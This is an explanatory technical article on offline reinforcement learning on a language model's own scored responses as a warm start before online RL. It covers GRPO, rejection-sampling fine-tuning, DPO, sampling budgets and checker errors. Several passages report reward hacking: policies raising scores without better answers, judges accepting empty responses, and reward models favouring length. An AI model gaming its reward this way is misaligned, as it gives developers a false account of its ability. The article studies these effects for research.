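# Offline reinforcement learning on self-generated responses before online reinforcement learning in language models

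## The two training stages and the terms they use

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers sometimes split this training into two stages. In the *offline stage*, the model learns from a fixed set of its own responses that the developers collected and scored beforehand. In the *online stage*, it learns from new responses that it writes as training proceeds. An offline stage meant to prepare the model for an online one is called a *warm start*.

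The reason for a warm start is that online RL can only reinforce responses the model writes. If the model almost never writes a correct response, there is almost nothing to reinforce. It is not obvious that the model's own earlier responses can help with this, since they come from the same model.

### The policy and its reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$:

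$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

RL researchers call this distribution over responses the *policy*. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Sampling at a higher *temperature* flattens the token probabilities, which makes the responses more varied.

A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number that rates one response. On math and coding tasks it usually comes from a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, the reward for a math response is 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Where no reference answer exists, developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons between responses to output a score. They can also use a judge, an ordinary language model instructed to grade or compare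 responses. Learned scores are easier to exploit than a checker's. DeepSeek kept reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its answers. Checkers still give full marks to a right answer that follows from bad reasoning.

Training then tries to maximize the expected reward, often with a penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

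The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The reference is usually the model that entered online training, so after a warm start the penalty pulls the policy back towards the model from the offline stage. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, credits the penalty with more stable training and less reward hacking. Many recent training runs on math leave it out. According to Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, dropping the penalty helps reasoning when a checker supplies the reward, but the penalty remains essential when a learned model does.

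### Offline and off-policy are different things

Training is *online* if it gathers new data and *offline* if it does not. Data are *on-policy* if they come from the policy that training is updating and *off-policy* if they come from any other. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) separates the two pairs of terms this way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that an older term, "batch RL", sometimes means offline RL and sometimes means a loop that keeps collecting data.

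Fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of answers from a stronger model is offline and off-policy. Online training on responses sampled from the current policy is on-policy. A warm start on self-generated responses is harder to classify because the data start on-policy and can become off-policy as the model changes. Suppose developers sample 50,000 responses from a model and then train that model on them. The data are on-policy at the first update because the model is still the one that generated them. Later updates change the model but use the same responses, so after a thousand updates it may be learning from responses it would no longer generate.

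In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) show the same thing in the gradient. The part of their offline gradient that comes from the model's own samples resembles an online policy gradient at the start of training, while the current weights are still close to the weights that generated the samples. The resemblance fades as training continues.

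*DeepSeekMath* (2024) isolates this drift by comparing two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct math solutions. One run used solutions from the initial model, and the other used solutions sampled from the current policy throughout training. The two runs did about equally well early on, but the run with fresh data later did clearly better.

Data can be somewhat stale without much harm, though. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat offline and online training as two ends of one scale, set by the number of updates $s$ between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO (direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses). Accuracy on the Math500 benchmark rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with no refresh, to 58.9%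 with a refresh every 100 updates, and to 58.7% with a refresh at every update. On open-ended chat prompts, however, an interval of 100 was too unstable. Both experiments compare offline with online training and don't run one before the other, so they give a reason to include an online stage but don't measure what a warm start adds to it.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The online method in most of the relevant experiments is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The method it modifies, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. Each response gets an *advantage*:

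$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight responses in a group for one math problem are correct, and each correct response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a correct response gets more weight when correct responses are rarer. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, and the group, called a *zero-signal group*, contributes nothing to the update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a popular variant that keeps only groups with at least one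 correct and one incorrect response.

The full objective, in which each token carries the advantage of its response, is

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

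Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its old value in one round. The objective includes the ratio because even online training is usually slightly off-policy. In DeepSeek's runs, the model generated 8,192 responses at a time and the trainer split them into sixteen batches with one update each, so only the first update was strictly on-policy.

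The formula has changed little in use. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the same advantage but omits the KL penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation or by response length.

### Describing a starting point

Whether GRPO has anything to learn from depends on the policy that enters the online stage, and a few quantities describe that policy.

The *pass rate* $p$ is the probability that one sampled response to a prompt is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, which for independent samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. A prompt with a pass rate of 5% has a pass@16 of about 56%.

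An average pass rate doesn't show how success is distributed across problems. One policy might always solve half the problems in a set and never solve the other half, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have an average pass rate of 50%, but at $k=8$ the first still scores 50% and the second scores more than 99%. The first policy would produce only zero-signal groups for GRPO.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. At one position it is $-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log \pi_\theta(v)$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary, and researchers usually report an average over many positions. It is zero when a single token has all the probability. If a policy with very low entropy is sampled eight times, it generates nearly the same response each time, and those responses tend to get the same score.

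*Coverage* is how much probability a policy gives to good responses, and so how readily sampling finds them. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses the word in this sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the classic offline RL definition, which is whether a dataset contains the actions that the target policy would take. On a single prompt with a right-or-wrong checker, coverage in the first sense is the pass rate. The broader term is useful across a set of prompts, or where a problem has several good solutions and the policy can find only one.

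### The pipeline in order

1. The developers choose a set of prompts and have the starting policy write several responses to each.
2. A checker, reward model or judge scores every response.
3. The policy trains on this fixed set, with no new sampling. Developers may go back to the first step with the improved policy and repeat the cycle a few times.
4. They pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the offline run and hand it over.
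5. That checkpoint starts the online stage, where it writes fresh responses, receives rewards and updates, over and over.

In the simplest version, only the weights carry over to the online stage at the fourth step. Ma and colleagues distinguish three roles for offline knowledge in online RL. It can set the starting point, anchor the objective as a reference, or supply extra data during training. A warm start always plays the first role. It also plays the second if a KL penalty uses the warm-started model as its reference, and the third if the developers keep mixing the old responses into the online batches.

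### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

The simplest way to run the offline stage is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The developers throw away the responses that failed the check and train on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. This is a simple form of offline RL, though some authors call it supervised learning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025), for example, describes it as supervised fine-tuning on data the model wrote, done before RL begins, while *Llama 2* lists it as one of its two RL algorithms.

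The argument for calling it RL is short. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, write down the gradient of the expected reward when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Wrong responses have zero reward and contribute nothing to the gradient, so it matches the gradient of supervised training on the correct responses. At the first update, the two procedures therefore change the weights in the same direction, apart from sampling details and weighting. They diverge afterwards because standard RL samples from the latest policy, while the offline version samples from a fixed earlier one. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference in sampling. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarizes a related result by Qin and Springenberg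 that supervised fine-tuning optimizes a lower bound on the RL objective, and that the bound gets looser as the policy moves away from its reference.

Patel has a reservation about discarding wrong responses, because a model that trains only on its successes gets no explicit signal against its errors. GRPO, by contrast, gives wrong responses in a mixed group a negative advantage. Discarding them does make training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that without negative examples the objective has an upper bound, so training cannot diverge by driving the probability of bad responses ever lower.

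### History

The offline stage was developed first. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the loop. The resulting model scored 72.5% on the CommonsenseQA benchmark, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The loop stalled on problems the model never solved, so they added a variant that supplied the answer as a hint. In 2023, Gulcehre and colleagues applied a similar loop, called ReST, to machine translation. They used a reward model and a rising quality threshold, and offered ReST as an alternative to online RL that needs less compute. Llama 2, released in July 2023, used the offline and online stages in sequence. Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning up to the fourth version of its chat model, then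 ran PPO from the resulting checkpoint. In the rejection-sampling stage, only the 70-billion-parameter model trained on its own samples, while the smaller models used it as a teacher and trained on its samples.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper compared a model trained without a warm start to one trained with it. R1-Zero was trained with GRPO directly from the base model, and its pass rate on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples. These began as correct R1-Zero responses, but human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them, so they were not purely self-generated. After this stage, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, but 71.7% on the instruction-following test IF-Eval, where R1-Zero scored 46.6%. Online RL then raised its AIME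 score to 74.0%. Another round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning, with non-reasoning data mixed in, raised it to 78.1%, and a last round of RL raised it to 79.8%. R1's final lead over R1-Zero is under two points and comes after several extra stages, so it cannot be attributed to the warm start. R1-Zero's results do show that a base model with enough coverage can be trained with online RL without a warm start.

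## Generating and scoring the model's own responses

### Choosing prompts and sampling responses

An offline dataset starts with prompts whose responses the developers can score. For math, Lanchantin and colleagues began with NuminaMath, a large collection of problems with reference answers. They removed proofs, which cannot be checked by comparing final answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without useful reasoning. They also removed synthetic problems because their reference answers might be wrong. Of the 261,440 problems left, they held out 1,980 each for validation and testing.

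Comparing checkpoints from the offline run requires prompts that the run never used, especially when the model trains repeatedly on the same responses. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after 16 epochs (passes through the dataset), models predicted the tokens of their training responses almost perfectly, whether the set held 200 examples or 3,200. A high pass rate on the training prompts may then reflect memorization.

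Lanchantin and colleagues generated training responses at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, and test responses at 0.6. Lower temperatures make responses more alike, so extra samples add less new information. Any temperature other than 1 also makes the data slightly off-policy, even before the first update.

Developers usually apply simple filters besides the correctness check. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B in rounds, each using about 1,100 selected responses. They dropped responses that had no boxed final answer, contained no digits or repeated themselves too much, and they cut off any text after the first boxed answer. They also tried keeping the responses with the highest average entropy. On AIME 2024, this raised pass@k from 58.8% with the filters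 alone to 68.3%, but lowered single-sample accuracy from 20.3% to 16.4%.

Removing duplicates can shrink a dataset considerably. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. Even at a temperature of 1.2, the model wrote only 3.37 distinct queries per 16 samples. Without deduplication, a dataset built from such samples would mostly repeat the model's most common solutions.

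### What a correct response costs

If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of samples $N$ needed for the first correct one follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(N=n) = (1-p)^{n-1}p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p}$$

Getting one correct response takes two samples on average for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, and 100 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01. After 100 samples, the second prompt still has a 37% chance of having no correct response, and getting that chance below 5% takes 299 samples. Collecting $m$ correct responses at a pass rate of $p$ takes $m/p$ samples on average. Failures use particularly large amounts of compute for agents such as the one Golubev and colleagues trained to fix software, where one sample can take dozens of steps.

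Many pipelines draw the same number of samples for every prompt, so correct responses to easy prompts dominate the dataset. For example, with 16 samples each, three prompts with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 yield an expected 14.4, 4.8 and 0.16 correct responses. The easiest prompt then supplies 74% of the data and the hardest less than 1%. Keeping at most four correct responses per prompt roughly evens out the first two, but doesn't add any for the third.

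In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this skew in MetaMathQA, a dataset of math solutions written by GPT-3.5, which had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in its source, the MATH training set. They compared equal sampling with two other rules. "Uniform" samples each prompt until it has 40 correct responses. "Prop2Diff" sets each prompt's target number of correct responses in proportion to its failure rate, up to 192. Trained on about 590,000 examples in each case, Llama3-8B scored 39.7% on the MATH test with equal sampling, 45.3% with Uniform and 46.6% with Prop2Diff. On the easier GSM8K test, the three scores were within 1.4 points of one another.

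This took far more sampling. Over 90% of prompts reached the Uniform target after about 5 million samples in total, with a limit of 2,048 per prompt. For Prop2Diff, reaching 90% took more than 15 million samples in total and a limit of at least 8,000 per prompt. Tong and colleagues went past 95%, which took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computation on one A100 GPU. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might have made little difference to the results.

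In *DART-Math*, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL generated all the responses and no online stage followed, so the results are evidence about allocating samples but not about self-training. Reallocating samples raised the average score across six benchmarks by only about one point for DeepSeekMath-7B, the student most closely related to DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, compared with 4.5 points for Llama3-8B. Tong and colleagues attribute the small gain to DeepSeekMath-7B's extensive math pretraining, but reallocation could also help less when a model trains on its own responses.

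Spending the whole sampling budget on the hardest prompts is not best either. After $k$ samples on a prompt with pass rate $p$, one more raises the chance of having at least one success by $(1-p)^k p$. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses this formula to divide computation at test time. The gain is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$, so a 17th sample helps most on prompts with pass rates near 6% and less on a prompt at 0.1%.

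Developers don't know $p$ beforehand, but they can estimate it from a small first batch of samples. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), every problem gets 2 samples, unsolved problems get 10 more, and those still unsolved get 100 more. *HS-STaR* (2025) instead uses the remaining budget for "boundary" problems, which are at the edge of what the model can solve. If the budget averages 16 samples per problem, the estimate uses 4 of them, and a quarter of the problems are at the boundary, each boundary problem gets 48 more samples.

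### Errors in the scores

Harder prompts also make scoring errors more harmful. Suppose a checker accepts every correct response and also accepts a wrong one with probability $a$. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{p + a(1-p)}$$

With $a = 0.05$, this share is about 5% for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, but 83% for one with a pass rate of 0.01. A checker that works well on average can therefore leave mostly wrong responses in the hardest part of the dataset. Similarly, *AdaSTaR* (2025) reports that when sampling favored harder problems, right answers with flawed reasoning increased by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o.

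Correct responses often contain flawed reasoning even without that bias. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to inspect correct responses from three other models and found unreliable reasoning, such as guessed answers or skipped steps, in 20% to 40% of them. Their experiments suggest that such responses help early in RL, when the model can't yet produce sound solutions, but hinder its learning later. This is a reason to keep some of them in a warm start, though Ding and colleagues tested only online RL.

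Whether a checker tends to accept wrong responses or reject correct ones depends on what it checks. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that programs comparing final answers mostly err by rejecting correct responses. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Such an error only loses data in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but it can do more damage in DPO because a correct response may become the rejected response in a pair.

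Language-model judges accept wrong responses more often than they reject correct ones. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi also describe judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon. Reward models also have biases. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses to chat prompts grow longer during online training because their reward model favored length. A dataset selected with that reward model would also favor longer responses, which is one of several ways that filtering can introduce reward hacking into the data.

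Weak unit tests accept the same wrong program every time it appears. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 programming tasks. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred generated tests per task. An audit of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set found that 47.6% were actually wrong. The model already wrote the same wrong programs before training, so a dataset sampled then would have included them too. After 400 updates, however, the runs with weak tests were only 0.2 points behind on held-out tasks.

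The pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their frequency. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted numbers within an interval around the correct answer. Halving the interval and placing it on one side of the answer lowered the initial rate of false acceptances, but training went worse because the model learned to over- or underestimate.

These experiments all used online RL, where a new attempt at the same prompt can get a different score, so a checker's errors partly average out if they are random. In a fixed dataset, developers usually score each response once. A wrong program that passed is then a training target in every epoch, and the later epochs add no new evidence about whether it is correct. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found a similar effect over repeated rounds of self-training.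 Accuracy fell on the examples that the model had originally answered wrongly, although training still worked as long as wrong examples did not dominate.

A fixed dataset has the advantage that developers can inspect and rescore it before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and compared the two sets of tests on them. This audit took little compute and predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Some errors in the data are also tolerable. When Deng and colleagues deliberately included 5% incorrect responses in their training data, single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by less than two points and pass@k rose by about four.

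### Prompts the model never solves

Some prompts yield no correct response in any practical number of samples. Whether a prompt counts as "never solved" depends on that number. For example, a prompt with a 4% pass rate has about a 7% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Many such prompts do stay unsolved, however. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that the small model Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 samples. After 1,200 GRPO updates, more than 75% of them still had no correct responses in the test samples.

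Developers can get successful responses to such prompts by giving the model outside help. In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the final answer. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compresses a reference solution into a hint and uses it only when all samples for a prompt score the same. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals part of the reference solution after every unguided attempt has failed. Because a hint may not help, it keeps a guided response only if that response earns a higher reward than every unguided one. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model than the student, writes a solution in steps, and the student sees part of it.

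The benefit of showing the model a reference solution varies. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each of 4,428 math problems with a reference solution and 64 without. The model solved 70.82% of the problems with the reference and 68.58% without it. It solved 5.85% of the problems only with the reference and 3.61% only without it. Part of the 5.85% is probably luck, since a second run without the reference would also solve some problems that the first one missed.

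A response is self-generated in the strict sense if the model wrote all of it from the prompt alone. Rejection sampling then draws from

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

which is the policy restricted to its correct responses. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) notes that no other distribution over correct responses is closer to the policy in KL divergence. With a hint $h$, the model samples from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)$ instead, and training then usually drops the hint from the prompt. The model still wrote every token, but it might almost never write that response unaided. Such data are better described as guided than as self-generated. If the response includes a revealed opening, those tokens come from someone else, and a complete solution from a teacher is not self-generated at all.

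*RETOOLSQL* combines plain and guided responses. Kakkar and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per training question from Gemma 4 31B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. If any attempts succeeded, they kept the model's own correct reasoning. If all 16 failed, they showed the model the reference query and asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept this guided reasoning only if the final query returned the right data, and they removed reasoning that gave away the reference. The paper calls the guided responses "privileged-teacher traces", but it describes the model itself reading the reference and names no separate teacher.

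Kakkar and colleagues tested on 1,534 questions about databases that the training questions did not cover. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised accuracy from 71.19% to 72.69% and pass@16 from 76.9% to 81.29%. Online RL without the warm start reached a higher accuracy, 73.66%, but a pass@16 of only 77.2%. The two stages together reached 74.32% accuracy, 0.66 points or about ten questions more than RL alone, and 81.94% pass@16. Kakkar and colleagues credit the guided responses for the large rise in pass@16. This is plausible, but they did not test a warm start on the unguided responses alone, so *RETOOLSQL* doesn't show how well purely self-generated data would have worked.

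### How often to regenerate the data

The simplest schedule generates the dataset once. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) sampled eight responses to each prompt in a math training set and ran GRPO only on those responses. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 44.2% with 1,259 small-batch updates and 41.9% with 157 large-batch updates, so extra updates helped more than fresher data. In a second experiment with 4,096 updates, occasionally regenerating the responses still mattered.

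Developers can also regenerate the data in rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version in which the latest policy generates each new batch of responses, and training then restarts from the initial model on all the data collected so far. Results improve as the rounds get shorter, but each extra round requires training another model.

Lanchantin and colleagues compare schedules most directly, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different refresh intervals $s$. For math, a checker scored the responses, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They skipped prompts that didn't have both. For chat, they used 1,000 user prompts from the WildChat dataset and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They ran GRPO only fully online.

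The math columns show accuracy averaged over 50 responses per problem. The chat columns show scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. A dash marks a setting with no reported score.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
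| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on math. On chat, it achieved about a quarter of online DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval and a little under half on Arena-Hard. The semi-online and online methods are hard to rank on math because the standard errors are above one point on Math500 and around five on AMC23.

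In the math experiments, the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model in the DPO objective, while the offline run kept it fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data's age. In the chat experiments, every run kept the reference model fixed and offline DPO still did much worse, so updating the reference model cannot explain the whole gap.

The two tasks also differ in how often training reuses a response. With 1,000 chat prompts and 32 per batch, an epoch lasts about 32 updates, so training would go through the same data about three times if responses were refreshed every 100 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues found this setting too unstable. In the much larger math set, 100 updates cover only a small part of the data. Repetition may therefore have caused some of the instability, in addition to the age of the responses.

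These results suggest that a single offline round used as a warm start can improve a policy substantially, but will probably leave much of the available gain to the online stage. When the responses only need to be refreshed occasionally, as on the large math set, many machines can generate them in parallel without waiting for the latest weights, so a few offline rounds are a practical alternative to one long run on increasingly outdated responses.

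## Training objectives for the fixed dataset

Once every response has a score, a training objective turns the scores into updates. The common objectives produce more similar first updates than their formulas suggest, but their updates diverge as training continues on the same responses. In the formulas below, $\pi_0$ is the policy that generated the dataset, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, which starts out identical to $\pi_0$.

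### Filtered training and hard prompts

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimizes the next-token loss on correct responses only:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_x c(x) \sum_{i:\, r_i=1} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The factor $c(x)$ sets how much each correct response to a prompt counts, which affects what training optimizes. If the developers pool all correct responses into one dataset, $c(x)=1$ for every prompt. If they keep one correct response per prompt, or average over a prompt's $K$ correct responses so that $c(x)=1/K$, every solved prompt counts equally.

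For one prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is the pass rate $p$, so Zelikman and colleagues' gradient of the expected reward is also the gradient of $p$:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Dividing by $p$ turns this average over all samples into an average over the correct ones:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, r(x,y)=1\big]$$

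With $N$ samples per prompt, pooling the successes gives an expected first update of $N\nabla p$, because each prompt contributes one term per success. Keeping only one success per prompt gives $\nabla \log p$. Relative to pooling, this multiplies a prompt's weight by $1/p$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 100 at a pass rate of 0.01.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the common methods all do gradient ascent on an increasing function of the pass rate $p$. The function is roughly $\log p$ for rejection sampling, $p$ for plain policy gradients, and roughly $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO, which weights $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With only $N$ samples per prompt, some hard prompts get no correct response, so rejection sampling's weight on $\nabla p$ falls from $1/p$ to $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. This follows from a result in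 *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The table gives the weights at three pass rates, with pooling set to 1.

| Pass rate | All successes pooled | One success, unlimited samples | One success, 16 samples | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 14.9 | 10.1 |

Researchers disagree about whether extra weight on hard prompts helps. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$, since a flexible enough model would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that a method close to $\log p$ beat GRPO on every model and task tested, and needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time for the same result. Those runs were online and used fresh scores. In a fixed dataset, the extra weight also falls on the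 prompts where false acceptances are most common, so keeping one success per prompt can give a wrong response as much influence as a sound solution to an easy prompt.

### Why the match with online training ends

Both gradient formulas assume that the responses come from $\pi_\theta$. After some updates they still come from $\pi_0$, and the on-policy gradient would need a correction:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\rho(y)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

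Filtered training leaves out $\rho$. If a correct response has become ten times as likely, online RL samples it ten times as often, while the fixed dataset gives it the same weight as before. The two procedures can therefore lead to different policies. Suppose $\pi_0$ solves a problem by method A in 20% of samples and by method B in 5%. With many samples, filtered training approaches a policy that uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, matching their shares of the correct responses. Online RL does not hold the policy at this ratio, so it can drift towards using A alone.

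The baseline, the expected reward that GRPO subtracts, also changes its role. On fresh data, subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero under $\pi_\theta$. Under $\pi_0$ it doesn't, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] + b\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

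A positive baseline thus pushes the policy away from every response in the dataset, and lowering the baseline adds supervised training on those responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) both explain AsymRE this way. AsymRE subtracts slightly less than the group's mean reward, which keeps the policy closer to its old responses.

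### Eight responses under three objectives

Take the GRPO example again, in which two of eight responses to a math problem are correct.

Filtered training puts half the weight on each of the two correct responses and none on the six wrong ones. The group-normalized advantages are again about +1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for wrong ones. DPO can form $2 \times 6 = 12$ pairs of one correct and one wrong response, with each correct response in six pairs and each wrong one in two. All pairs count equally at the first update, so DPO pushes each correct response up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down.

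The values 1.73 and 0.58 are also in a 3:1 ratio, so DPO on all twelve pairs and the group-normalized gradient start in the same direction, leaving aside length normalization. Filtered training starts in a different direction for these eight responses, but averaged over many draws of eight, all three methods initially follow $\nabla p$ for this prompt.

The way pairs are formed affects how prompts are weighted, as $c(x)$ did. Using every pair gives each prompt's $\nabla p$ equal weight. Using one random pair per prompt, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in their math runs, instead follows the gradient of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ on prompts that have a pair, which gives more weight to both very hard and very easy prompts.

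### Weighted likelihood

With graded rewards, developers can keep every response and weight it by quality:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = \exp(A_i/\beta)$$

The exponential comes from the KL-penalized objective. With $\pi_0$ as the reference, the policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Supervised training on exponentially weighted samples from $\pi_0$ teaches the model to imitate this optimal policy. A small $\beta$ gives weight only to the best responses, which is equivalent to filtered training, while a large $\beta$ weights good and bad responses almost equally.

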